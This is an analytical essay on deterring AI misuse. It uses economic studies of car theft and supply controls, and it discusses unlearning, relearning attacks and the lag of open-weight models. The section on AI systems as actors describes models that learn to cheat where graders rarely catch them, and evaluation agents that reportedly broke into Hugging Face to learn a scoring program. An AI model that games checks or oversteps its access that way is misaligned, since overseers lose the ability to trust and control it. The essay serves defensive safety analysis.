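Terrorist attacks are so rare that even a large effect from a security measure is hard to detect. If a country expects two attacks on its airports in a decade, and attacks occur independently, the chance of a decade with none is e⁻², or 14 percent. If a new measure halves the rate, the chance rises to e⁻¹, or 37 percent. A decade without an attack is therefore less than three times as likely with the measure as without it, which is weak evidence for something that may have cost billions.

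*Deterrence, Hardening and Displacement* (2017), a presentation on aviation security, mentions about 4,000 exercises in one year in which testers played the attacker, and 8,000 other assessments. These can measure how often screeners find a hidden weapon, but not how many people the screeners deterred from attempting an attack. The presentation suggests the more modest goal of making attackers delay, choose a softer target, use a less reliable method or commit more resources. Each of these gives the authorities more time or a better chance to stop the plot. RAND likewise presents its framework as a way to compare the deterrent value of alternative systems, which is easier than counting the attacks that one system prevented.

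### Trackers that thieves could not see

Car thefts are frequent enough to support firmer conclusions. LoJack is a radio transmitter hidden inside a car. When the owner reports a theft, the police switch it on remotely and follow the signal. Thieves cannot tell from the outside which cars have one, so a LoJack does not make them less likely to take the car it is in. Ayres and Levitt (1998), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, noted that any effect on theft would therefore have to come from thieves' fear that any car might have one.

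The LoJack car tracker reached Massachusetts in 1986, South Florida in 1988 and ten more markets by the end of 1994, so economists could relate its arrival to changes in theft. NBER's *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), a summary of their working paper, reports that theft rates fell by 50 percent in Boston, 35 percent in Newark and almost 20 percent in the Los Angeles area. Those falls could have had other causes, so the more useful figure is the statistical estimate that every three trackers in central cities prevented about one theft a year. Other crimes hardly changed, which makes a general fall in crime an unlikely explanation and suggests that few car thieves switched to burglary.

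The effect is surprisingly large given that only 1.5 to 2 percent of cars in the American study had LoJack, according to *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2008). But car thieves steal repeatedly. At 2 percent, someone who steals 50 cars a year has a 64 percent chance of taking at least one with a tracker (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). Workshops that dismantle stolen cars for parts run a similar risk, because one tracked car can lead the police to the whole business. LoJack led to the breakup of 53 such workshops in Los Angeles alone.

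Because the protection extends to everyone's cars, the person who pays for the tracker gets less than a tenth of the benefit. Ayres and Levitt concluded that people would buy far too few trackers if left to themselves.

### Trackers that everyone knew about

Ford installed LoJack free in certain new models in four Mexican states, and its dealers advertised which models had it, so thieves could tell which cars to avoid. In *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, Gonzalez-Navarro (2013) studied the effect using insurers' theft reports from 1999 to 2004. Thieves might have moved to other states, so he could not treat cars there as an unaffected comparison group. He instead compared each group of cars with its own earlier record, allowing for local trends.

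The risk of theft for the protected cars fell by 48 percent, or about 119 thefts a year. In states without the programme, thieves took about 22 more cars of the same models each year. These thefts offset about 18 percent of the reduction, leaving 97 fewer thefts a year overall. He found no clear shift to other models, probably because much of the demand was for parts that fit a particular car.

So even a visible measure prevented much more crime than it displaced. The displacement figure is somewhat uncertain, though. In the 2008 version of the study, Gonzalez-Navarro concluded that thefts in neighbouring states replaced most of those prevented. Displaced crimes are spread thinly over many places, and estimates of them can change a lot with the data and the statistical model.

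That earlier version also contains an example of deterrence working through what thieves believe. All the protected cars had active trackers when new, but only 40 percent still did after three years, because many owners stopped paying for the service. The reduction in theft stayed roughly the same, presumably because thieves could not tell whose subscription had lapsed.

### A lock on every new car

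An immobiliser prevents a car from starting without its key. It reduces theft mostly by lowering s and raising E, whereas a tracker raises the risk of capture. The European Union required an immobiliser in every new car from October 1998, and the share of new Dutch cars with one rose from about 20 percent to 100 percent in four years. Van Ours and Vollaard (2013), in *The Engine Immobilizer*, used this sudden change to measure the device's effect on theft. They compared thefts of 24 models in the Netherlands from 1995 to 2008, separating cars made before and after the device became standard and adjusting for model, car age and year of theft.

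*The engine immobiliser* (2016), the published version of their study, puts the net reduction in theft at 40 percent after allowing for thefts that moved to cars without the device, compared with 46 to 50 percent in the working paper. Part of the difference may come from reading a change in a logarithm as a percentage. The researchers modelled the logarithm of the theft rate, and a change of −0.46 in a logarithm means a fall of 1 − e^(−0.46), or 37 percent. By the same conversion, thefts of older, unprotected cars rose by about 30 percent, though that estimate was imprecise.

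The device worked best against opportunists. The working paper's figures imply that thefts fell by about half for the two cheapest classes of car, which joyriders and people stranded after a night out tend to take, and by 15 to 29 percent for the three more expensive classes. Professional thieves had reason to go to more trouble. Some stole the keys first or hauled the car away on a truck, and about ten years after the rule took effect, some learned to defeat the device itself.

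Even so, the rule saved more than it cost. Preventing one theft required fitting 34 cars at 50 euros each, or 1,700 euros in total, while van Ours and Vollaard cite estimates of 5,000 to 12,000 euros for the social cost of a theft. They found no sign that thieves had turned to motorcycles. In the United States, Farrell (2025) found in *The great American car crime decline* that thefts of vehicles with immobilisers fell by 80 percent relative to a matched control group. The comparison would exaggerate the benefit if thieves moved on to the cars in that group.

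These studies suggest that crime falls most when offenders can't tell which targets are protected, or when few unprotected ones remain. It shifts to other targets when offenders can easily identify unprotected ones that are just as useful to them. Compulsory immobilisers gradually left thieves with fewer such targets as old cars without them were scrapped.

### What deters someone from misusing a model

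A developer's monitoring resembles LoJack to users who know about it, because nobody outside the company can tell which conversations will attract a reviewer's attention. Monitoring can therefore discourage many kinds of misuse, including some that the developer hasn't thought of. But it resembles Ford's advertised trackers when people choose between developers, because a criminal can find out which companies check their users and go to one that doesn't.

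With identity checks, a banned user loses an identity that is hard to replace, rather than just $200, and is easier for the police to find. The checks are a weaker deterrent if criminals can cheaply use somebody else's identity.

AI can also weaken deterrence by reducing the effort a crime takes. Anthropic argues in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) that AI has largely closed the gap in labour and tools between state-sponsored hackers and individuals. Suppose the fraudster's effort would have cost $9,000 without a model. The right-hand side would then have been $11,000, and he would not have attempted the fraud. With the model's help, the right-hand side is only $4,000, so the developer has to make up the difference to restore the earlier level of deterrence.

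### What misuse reports cannot show

Anthropic's report describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They cover seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons and distillation, which here means covertly copying a model's abilities into another model. The people responsible included suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals and spyware sellers. Anthropic says the cases are the most notable and novel it has found and "aren't typical misuse".

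The report is good evidence that Anthropic catches some serious offenders, but not of what fraction it catches, because the company has no count of the ones it missed. A separate Anthropic analysis drew on 832 accounts banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The chance of being caught was 50 percent if another 832 accounts escaped notice, but about 1 percent if 80,000 did. A rise in bans is also ambiguous, since it could mean better detection or more misuse.

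A blocked request also doesn't always mean that an attacker was stopped. ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes a blocked request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the chikungunya virus to study how it spreads and evades the immune system. The user may have been an ordinary scientist, since Anthropic acknowledged that such work could lead to better vaccines as well as a more dangerous virus.

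Anthropic found no misuse of its stronger Fable and Mythos models apart from one case of distillation. That is encouraging, but the public had access to Fable 5 for only a little over two of the nine months. The safeguards may have worked, criminals may have stayed away, or criminals may not yet have had time to do much that Anthropic could detect.

Developers could estimate how many misused accounts they miss by using a method ecologists use to count fish. Ecologists catch and mark some fish, then check how many in a second catch are marked. Suppose automated systems flag 500 misused accounts and investigators, working separately, find 200, of which 50 were also flagged. The automated systems caught a quarter of the investigators' sample. If that sample is representative, there are about 2,000 misused accounts, of which the company has found 650. The true total would be higher if skilled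 offenders tend to escape both methods, but even a rough minimum would be more informative than a list of successes.

A developer could measure deterrence by introducing identity checks in different countries at different times and tracking estimated total misuse in each. LoJack, a system for recovering stolen cars, reached different cities at different times in the same way. The developer would also have to check whether the same people had moved to other services, which one company can't do alone.

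Publishing cases may raise offenders' estimate of q. It may also raise their estimate of s, since readers learn that some operations harmed many victims before Anthropic stopped them.

### Who is not deterred

According to a summary of *Deterring Terrorism*, an article in *International Security*, sceptics usually give three reasons why terrorists can't be deterred: they are irrational, they value their political goals far above anything a government could threaten, and nobody can find them. In the formula, the first reason means that terrorists don't make the calculation at all, the second that G is enormous, and the third that q is close to zero. *Deterring Terrorism* argues that each claim is either wrong or has different implications for deterrence than sceptics think. Under the formula, even a fanatic has little reason to spend years on a plan that is certain to fail, so measures that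 reduce s may deter someone whom no prison sentence would.

State hackers are a clearer exception to deterrence by punishment. One operation in Anthropic's report was consistent with Russian state espionage and targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Operators who work for a government expect it to protect them, so F is close to zero. The group also used AI to rebuild its tools automatically when security products detected them, so each detection set it back less.

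Thieves can also shift the penalty to someone else. In another case, criminals stole API keys, the passwords that let a company's software use a hosted model, and used one of them for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Cutting off that key would stop the attacks, but any ban would fall on the company it was stolen from, a legitimate customer that would have passed an identity check.

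Attackers with little skill and no particular target are the most likely to give up. Heitzenrater and colleagues, following the security writer Bruce Schneier, think such attackers account for most attacks on the internet. In their model, even weak precautions, such as hiding a wireless network's name, can help by signalling that the owner takes security seriously, since a casual attacker can try the neighbours instead. For an AI developer, a fall in the number of casual offenders is therefore poor evidence about the few who could do the most damage.

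### When the AI system is the actor

Deterrence requires an actor that knows about the penalty, expects it and wants to avoid it. An AI agent that breaks its instructions may meet none of these conditions. An account ban is no loss to the agent, and the threat of shutdown can affect it only if it acts as though it had a reason to keep running.

Developers can give a model a lower score during training when it does something forbidden. Like refusal training, this makes the behavior less likely but leaves the ability in place.

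The penalty also applies only to what the graders detect. Suppose a forbidden shortcut earns a model 1 extra point and detection costs it 5. On average, the shortcut is worth

1 − 5q

points, so training discourages it if graders catch more than 20 percent of cases and reinforces it if they catch fewer. If graders catch half the shortcuts in ordinary tasks and only 5 percent in long, complicated ones, a model that can distinguish the two may learn to cheat only on the long ones. Its record on ordinary tasks would then look excellent.

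In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a research organisation that investigated the attack, reported in August that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents took part, apparently mainly to learn how the evaluation's scoring program worked. Any training these agents had received against unauthorised attacks did not remove their ability to carry one out or stop them from doing so.

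A tester can check whether a model's good conduct depends on the apparent chance of detection by giving it the same temptation to break a rule with and without signs that someone is watching. If the model breaks the rule in 1 percent of the watched trials and 10 percent of the unwatched ones, its good conduct depends at least partly on that chance. Equal rates are harder to interpret, because the model may have recognised both kinds of trial as tests. Until testers can rule that out, developers have more reason to rely on limits to what the model can access than on penalties in its training.

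### Deterrence between states

Governments may also try to deter each other from building dangerous AI. The best-known proposal is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, named after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction. It comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI. Under the proposal, if one state aggressively tried to dominate others through AI far beyond human ability, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might begin with espionage and covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, go as far as bombing data centres.

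Despite its name, the proposal relies mainly on denial, whereas mutual assured destruction relied on the threat of punishment. Sabotage lowers s, the chance that the project succeeds. But G, the value the government places on success, may be enormous. If a government values dominance at 100 times the cost of the project, the threat of sabotage alone will deter it only if it thinks the project has less than a 1 percent chance of succeeding. Sabotage that delays the project by a few months may not be enough, especially if the government keeps copies of the weights and spreads the work over several protected sites.

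Rivals would also need to know when to act. A missile launch is hard to miss, but a decisive advance in AI might come from a better training method running in a data centre that looks the same as before. Rivals may act too late if they set the threshold for action too high, or attack an ordinary commercial project if they set it too low. Either side could misread the other, and a strike on a nuclear power's territory could start the war the policy was meant to prevent.

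Supporters can reply that the largest data centres are hard to hide, that spies don't need perfect information, and that a government unsure of its rivals' threshold has a reason to stay well below it. They can also argue that states may sabotage each other's projects even if no one adopts a deterrence policy. If so, agreed thresholds and better communication would make mistakes less likely. This last argument is the strongest, but it supports talks and inspections more clearly than threats.

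No equivalent of the car-theft studies shows whether the threat of sabotage deters states from bidding for dominance. If no state makes a bid in the next ten years, the threat may have worked, or states may have lacked the money, chips or knowledge to try.

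## Checking for other routes to the same harm

A developer can remove a capability from one model completely and still leave the danger unchanged, because people who want dangerous help from AI have other ways to get it. A user may find the missing knowledge elsewhere and put it in the prompt, the model may work out the answer from what it still knows, or the user may turn to another developer's model. A relearning test on the first model would not detect any of these routes.

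### Telling the model what it lacks

Language models can often do a task they never met in training if the prompt describes it well enough, an ability that researchers call in-context learning. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, argue that this lets users put back what a developer has taken out. Let M be the original model, M′ the model after unlearning and x a question on the forbidden subject. The claim is that a user can find some text to add to the prompt so that

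M′(added text + x) ≈ M(x)

Their example is a model that recognises animals from six features: ears, eyes, a tail, large size, stripes and galloping. In this model, a cat is anything with ears, eyes and a tail; a tiger is a big striped cat; and a zebra is something big and striped that gallops. Even if the developer deletes the concept of a tiger perfectly, a user can restore it in one sentence, because the model still has the concepts of cat, size and stripes. Deleting stripes as well would make this harder, but the model would then lose the zebra too.

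The same problem affects a model that never saw a tiger in training, so a better unlearning method can't solve it. Shumailov and colleagues at Google DeepMind conclude that developers also need to filter a model's inputs and outputs.

The paper reports no experiment. Its tiger example makes the user's task look easier than it often is, because a laboratory procedure may depend on dozens of facts and the user has to know which ones the model lacks. If 40 are missing and the user has an independent 95 percent chance of finding each, the chance of finding them all is 13 percent (0.95⁴⁰).

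O'Brien and colleagues tested the argument on the language models they had trained on data with dangerous biology filtered out. They took the abstracts of 1,000 papers on that subject and had another model write a multiple-choice question from each. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. The models answered them once "closed-book" and once "open-book", with the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well on the open-book test, as did the unfiltered one.

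This confirms that filtering doesn't stop a model from using dangerous text that somebody gives it. It is weaker evidence of how much the model then helps that person, because the question was designed so that anyone holding the abstract could answer it without a model. O'Brien and colleagues make a similar point about search tools, which a person can also use directly. The more worrying user has a paper that is too difficult to follow, or has hundreds of papers and doesn't know which one matters. An open-book test of that case would need questions that the supplied text doesn't answer outright.

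A prompt can also supply much less text than retraining. O'Brien and colleagues retrained their models on about 150 million tokens of specialist biology, with two passes through the text. A prompt of 1 million tokens, which is long even by current standards, would hold less than 1 percent of that. Someone therefore has to choose what to include, and choosing well takes some of the expertise the user hoped to get from the model. A model with a good search tool can make some of these choices itself.

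Circuit breaking, the unlearning method that O'Brien and colleagues compared with filtering, partly makes up for this weakness. Models given both treatments resisted answering even when the abstract contained the answer. But none of the models withstood retraining combined with supplied text, so the developer of an open-weight model can't rely on the two treatments to stop a skilled user.

The developer of a hosted model has more options, because it can screen pasted documents and search results before the model reads them. It can also make use of the weakness. O'Brien and colleagues suggest training a model without the sensitive subject and connecting it to a database on that subject only for trusted users. This would work much like a detachable module, and the developer could update the database without retraining.

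Screening also has limits. Whether a passage is dangerous often depends on what the user already has. Shumailov and colleagues point out that a refusal can also give away information. If a model declines to discuss one chemical recipe out of ten, a malicious user learns which one to look into.

### Working out what the developer left out

A filter that removes every statement of a dangerous fact may leave many documents that hint at it. Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, asked whether a model could combine such hints during training. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, on thousands of short documents, each giving the distance or direction between a known city and an unnamed one with a label such as "City 50337". The documents identified the city only in combination, because each distance places it somewhere on a circle around a known city, and three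 circles are normally enough to fix a point.

The researchers hid five cities this way, with about 5,000 documents for each. They used only known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away, so that the model couldn't simply name a neighbour. They then asked which country City 50337 was in and what people ate there. GPT-3.5 answered correctly (France, for the country) much more often than a baseline that allowed for lucky guesses. The questions included no distances, and the model wrote out no reasoning.

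Four other tasks gave similar results. A model trained on the outcomes of single coin flips could report whether the coin was biased. A model trained on pairs of numbers could write out the function that connected them and compute its inverse. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task where Treutlein and colleagues compared the two.

GPT-3.5 did worse with up to 200 of the same documents in its prompt than it did after fine-tuning, so it was probably drawing the conclusion during training. This makes the conclusion hard to catch by reading the model's reasoning, because it may not appear in writing until somebody asks for it.

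Treutlein and colleagues call the ability unreliable, and GPT-3.5 failed to learn some of the functions at all. The result also may not carry over to a filtered model, for two reasons. First, the training data contained thousands of documents about each hidden fact and little else, while the hints that a filter misses would be scattered through billions of documents on other subjects. Second, GPT-3.5 already knew a great deal about Paris and only had to recognise it under a new label, while a model trained without virology would have to work out something new to it. The functions are a closer parallel, since the model had to state a rule that no document contained, but rules such as "divide by three and round down" are very simple.

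Later experiments have extended the finding without removing these doubts. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) tested a related kind of inference by training GPT-4o on descriptions of invented chatbots and then showing it sample replies. The model could name at least one of the chatbots from how that chatbot talked. The paper also cites work in which models trained to behave in a certain way could describe that behaviour, even though their training data never described it. All of these experiments planted the clues on purpose.

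Maiwald and colleagues found more direct but mixed evidence in protein models trained without data on viruses. The permitted data made up for part of what the filter had removed, but the models did not infer the missing virus families from the others.

None of this tests what a leading model could do by reasoning. Treutlein and colleagues did not let their models think step by step, whereas current models can write pages of reasoning before they answer. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered language models were small, had no training in conversation, and were less able than other open models of their size. They would probably have failed to derive a missing procedure even if a stronger model could.

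A developer with a larger filtered model could test this by listing the facts the filter removed, giving the model plenty of time to reason about each, and counting how many it works out without help. If it works out only isolated facts, the filter may still be worth having. If it can connect them into a working plan, the developer would also have to remove some of the facts it reasons from, which would do more harm to useful science.

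### Getting the same help from another model

An attacker who can use several systems will choose the one that helps most. If c₁ to cₙ are the levels of dangerous help that n systems can give, the level available to that attacker is

A = max(c₁, c₂, …, cₙ)

Suppose three models score 80, 70 and 65 on a test of dangerous knowledge. If only the first developer removes the knowledge from its model, the highest score available to a user falls from 80 to 70. If only the second or only the third does, it stays at 80. Those two developers can each truthfully say that acting alone would change nothing, but if both leave the knowledge in for that reason, the first developer's removal lowers the highest available score by only 10 points. If all three remove the knowledge, the highest available score falls to whatever a fourth system offers.

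The formula assumes that attackers know which system is best and can access it. Many won't, but some do try several systems. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* describes University of Cambridge research from July 2026, which found that Boko Haram militants had used chatbots from at least five companies, four American and one Chinese, for combat as well as propaganda.

Open-weight models matter most here because nobody can withdraw them. In May 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that the best of them trailed the best closed models by an average of four months. Epoch combines results from many tests into a single score for each model. For each day from January 1 to May 28, it took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which that model would have matched the best closed one. The open model counted as a match if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of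 the simulated re-runs Epoch used to account for uncertainty in the scores. Under a stricter rule, which required the open model's best-estimate score to be higher, the lag was six months.

Four months may also be too low. Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on tests whose questions are private, perhaps because their developers tune them more closely to public ones. An online forum post analyzing 17 tests supports this, with a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Leading companies also hold back some of their strongest models, so Epoch can't score them.

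Other estimates fall in a similar range. Mozilla, which advocates for open models, put the gap at about 4.4 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) put the open model Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the leaders and another, Amazon Ergo, 177 days behind.

An average over many subjects may not hold for the dangerous ones, so results on cyberattacks are more useful. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that these models were 4 to 7 months behind, compared with 6 to 10 months for models released in the first nine months of 2025. The strongest open-weight model in its tests was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai. On 70 short tasks, it matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In a simulated attack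 on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. A long run of that attack cost about $85 with either Claude model and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2.

The safeguards on the open-weight models barely hindered the testers. But the simulated networks had no active defenders, and AISI warned that its result doesn't predict when open-weight models will match the large jump in ability that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

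Later results suggest the jump may take longer to match. Barry's Epoch analysis, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a lag of that length for the newer GLM-5.3. AISI and the US government's CAISI jointly tested another Chinese model, Kimi K3, on 41 real flaws in the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, and that it helped with attacks without objecting.

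All these figures measure how long open models have taken to match closed ones, so a developer can't use them to tell when today's most dangerous ability will appear in a model that anyone can download. A developer also can't assume that an open model with the same overall score as a closed one has the same knowledge. If the leading companies filter biology out of their models and an open-weight developer doesn't, the open model could be more useful for biology on the day it comes out.

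The hardware needed to run the best open-weight models is another obstacle, though a shrinking one. According to Tom's Hardware, Kimi K3 is about 1.56 terabytes and needs at least eight of Nvidia's most powerful chips. On the index that Mozilla used, the best open model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below. Someone without that hardware can rent it or pay a company that hosts the model, but both leave a payment record.

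Older hosted models are another route to the same harm. Anthropic reported that weaker models could identify the same software flaws that Fable 5 had found for Amazon's researchers. If so, the bypass gave an attacker almost nothing new in that case, and suspending Fable 5 did not stop attackers from finding those flaws. But Anthropic ran the tests itself, and they covered only the flaws in Amazon's report. Weaker models that match a strong one on a few easy examples may do much worse on hard ones, so an official would also want to know what the bypass could get from Fable 5 on harder problems.

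### Whether closing one route helps

A measure can be useful even if other routes stay open. The history of the British gas supply is strong evidence for this. Household gas made from coal contained poisonous carbon monoxide. From the late 1950s, the industry moved to cleaner manufactured gas and then to natural gas from the North Sea, mainly because they were cheaper. *The British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications* (1988), by the criminologists Ronald Clarke and Pat Mayhew, examines what happened to suicide in England and Wales.

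Annual suicides fell from 5,714 in 1963 to 3,693 in 1975. Domestic gas accounted for more than 40 percent of suicides in 1963 and almost none in 1975. Annual suicides by all other means rose by roughly 300, which offset less than a sixth of the drop in gas suicides. Suicide increased in most other European countries over the same period, so a general improvement in medicine or living standards is unlikely to explain the fall.

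Clarke and Mayhew concluded that few of the people the change protected had turned to another method, although other methods existed throughout. A suicidal crisis often passes, and removing one danger from every home gave many people time to get through it.

American controls on the ingredients of methamphetamine had a very different result. In mid-1995, the Drug Enforcement Administration shut down two companies that supplied more than half of the chemicals used to make the drug nationwide. *The War on Drugs* (2009), by the economists Carlos Dobkin and Nancy Nicosia, found that the price of methamphetamine tripled and its purity fell from 90 percent to 20 percent. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by half, and use of the drug among people under arrest fell by 55 percent.

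The price returned to its original level within four months. Purity, hospital admissions and arrests came close to their earlier levels within 18 months. Dobkin and Nicosia also found no sign of a substantial fall in property or violent crime, even while the drug was scarce.

The two cases differ in what people stood to gain from finding a substitute. Nobody could make money by restoring poisonous gas to British homes, and the people at risk mostly did not look for a substitute. Drug makers had customers waiting, and the shortage tripled the reward for finding a new source of ingredients. The gas industry also permanently changed the supply to every home, whereas the American authorities closed only two suppliers, which others could replace.

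Even so, the action against the drug's suppliers did some good. If hospital admissions fell by half at once and then climbed back steadily over 18 months, they were down by an average of 25 percent during that time, so the action prevented about four and a half months' worth of admissions. A temporary effect can be large, though this one may not have justified the expense.

Misuse of AI includes both kinds of behaviour. Someone who asks a chatbot for dangerous help in a moment of anger may drop the idea if the chatbot can't provide it, even if a downloadable model could. A criminal group that earns money from stolen data will look for another model, and may pay for it. Safeguards can even create a business for people who sell access without them, as the drug shortage did for new suppliers. A developer that closes one route should therefore expect a lasting reduction in casual misuse, but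 mostly a delay for organised groups.

The value of a delay depends on how defenders can use it. In cybersecurity, AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time. Companies with early access to a strong closed model can use those months to find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers get an equally good model. In biology, four months is much less useful because vaccines, stockpiles of protective equipment and better ventilation usually take years. Keeping a capability out of one model for a few months may therefore postpone the danger without leaving anyone better prepared.

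### Can people forget how to do something dangerous?

The most complete way to close every route would be for the knowledge to disappear everywhere. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi disputed the common claim that nuclear weapons can't be uninvented. They argued that building a weapon depends on tacit knowledge, which is skill that people acquire through practice and from one another and can't fully write down. If designers retired without training successors, much of this skill would be lost even if the drawings and textbooks survived. A later generation would have to reinvent part of the technology instead of just copying it.

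Interviews with weapons designers and the history of early bomb programmes offer evidence on whether written information is enough to build a nuclear weapon. Soviet spies obtained detailed information about the American plutonium bomb, yet the Soviet Union took four years from the start of its crash programme in August 1945 to test its first bomb. Britain had sent scientists to work on the American project, and still took more than five years after deciding in January 1947 to build its own. These delays suggest that written information wasn't enough, but both countries spent much of that time building the plants to make plutonium, so the dates can't show how much of the delay came from missing skill.

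An American experiment is evidence against MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument. Between 1964 and 1967, the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, hired a few young physicists with no weapons experience and asked them to design a bomb from published sources. Experts judged their design credible. But the physicists never had to build the bomb, and the argument is strongest for the practical work of making the parts and getting them to perform.

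A later case supports them on that point. When the United States began to refurbish an old type of warhead in the 2000s, it found it could no longer make one of the materials, code-named Fogbank. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that the weapons agency had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left. The problem added $69 million to the cost and delayed the work by at least a year. But the agency did learn to make the material again, which suggests that a rich state with working laboratories can recover this kind of lost knowledge.

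MacKenzie and Spinardi accepted that such losses would be partial. A future designer would know that the weapon was possible, have far better computers than the first designers, and be able to borrow skills from civilian industry. If they are right, such losses would delay states for an uncertain time and hinder small groups much more, because small groups can't spend years on trial and error.

AI weakens this kind of protection in one respect. Nobody can fully write down what a language model has learned either, but anyone with the weights can copy them exactly. A skill that would have been lost with a group of retired designers can now survive in a file, so an open-weight model won't lose a dangerous ability through neglect. Models still mostly lack hands-on laboratory skill. A person attempting something difficult for the first time needs to see what went wrong and correct it, and it is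 unclear how much of that a model could teach through text, photographs and video.

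## Reaching a verdict on a measure

No single test can settle whether a measure is good enough to rely on. A relearning test may show that a capability is gone without showing how hard it would be to restore. Even if restoring it would be hard, the measure offers little protection if a similar model is free to download. The table gives seven criteria, each with a question and the evidence that would answer it.

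| Criterion | Question | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Threat and boundary | Whom should the measure stop, from doing what, and does the claim cover the weights, the service or the wider world? | A written requirement that gives the attacker's skill, money, time and access |
| What remains | What can that attacker still get from the system? | Relearning tests with a comparison model; for a hosted model, attempts to get past the controls |
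| Restoration cost | Can the attacker afford to bring the capability back? | The cheapest successful attack so far, itemised and dated |
| Known design | Does the measure work against someone who has read a description of it? | Attacks by testers who know the method and adapt to it |
| Other routes | Can the attacker get the same help elsewhere for less? | Results for other models, older versions and search tools on the same tasks |
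| Cost to legitimate users | What do harmless users lose? | Wrong refusals, weaker results on neighbouring subjects, lost privacy |
| Outside checking | Who besides the developer has confirmed the answers? | Reports from testers who had enough access and could publish bad results |

The answers don't add up like marks in an exam, because a measure that costs users nothing may also stop nobody. Let B be what an attacker can spend, C₀ the cost of getting the capability without the measure, R the cost of undoing or getting round the measure, and A the cost of the cheapest other route. The measure stops that attacker if

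C₀ ≤ B < min(R, A)

A filter that would cost $25,000 to undo stops someone with $1,000 only if no other model offers the same help for $1,000 or less. Whether stopping such people is worthwhile depends partly on how much the filter burdens legitimate users. Outside checking determines how far to trust the figures.

The evidence a developer most needs depends on what the developer claims. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, describes two kinds. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model lacks the dangerous capability. In a control case, the developer accepts that the model has the capability and argues that safeguards prevent its misuse. Anyone who claims to have removed a capability is making an inability case and needs more evidence than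 a low score after unlearning.

### How published criteria compare

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (2025) asks developers to state what their safeguards must achieve and against whom, list the safeguards, gather evidence that they work, plan regular reassessments, and decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. The institute also recommends that third parties gather or review some of the evidence.

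Regular reassessment is a useful addition to the seven criteria, since a new bypass can invalidate an earlier verdict on a classifier. But the five steps leave out model theft, the burden on legitimate users and whether the same help is available elsewhere. A developer could complete all five steps with a safeguard that rejected half of its customers' harmless questions.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) defines the threat precisely, as a novice with less than $30,000 and little or no relevant experience who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. Testers can check a claim about an attacker defined this specifically, which they couldn't do if the claim were about "bad actors".

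*Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) lists what to assess in an unlearning method: whether the effect holds when someone rephrases the question, whether harmless abilities survive, how much computing the method needs, and whether the result withstands attacks and relearning. The amount of computing matters to a developer choosing between methods, but needing less of it does not make a method protect people better.

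Barez and colleagues also want testers to check whether a model can rebuild a capability from its remaining knowledge, for instance by combining ordinary programming concepts into an attack. This check covers other ways of reaching the capability within the model, but not ways of reaching it through another company's model. They consider unlearning most promising for privacy, where the target is an identifiable record.

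*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research up to mid-2026, matches each kind of threat to the depth of unlearning it requires. The shallowest level is behavioral suppression, in which the model stops giving unwanted answers to ordinary prompts. At the middle level, the model's knowledge is weakened but partly recoverable. The deepest level is true forgetting, which makes the model equivalent to one trained without the material.

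Shankar and colleagues argue that suppression is enough for copyrighted text, because the harm lies in the output. Personal data requires the middle level, between suppression and true forgetting, since attackers can probe a model for traces of it. Hazardous knowledge requires true forgetting, and so do backdoors, which are hidden triggers someone has planted in the training data. They found no method that reliably achieves true forgetting.

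They are right to match the defence to the threat, but they expect too much of true forgetting, which they say holds against every class of attacker, including someone with full access to the weights. The filtered protein models meet their definition of true forgetting, yet Maiwald and colleagues easily restored what the filter had removed. The three levels describe what remains in a model but not how easily the rest could be restored.

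The survey's table also requires true forgetting for all hazardous knowledge, even when an attacker can only send prompts. That is too strict for a hosted model with secure weights. The accompanying text limits the requirement to cases where attackers may have access to the model itself.

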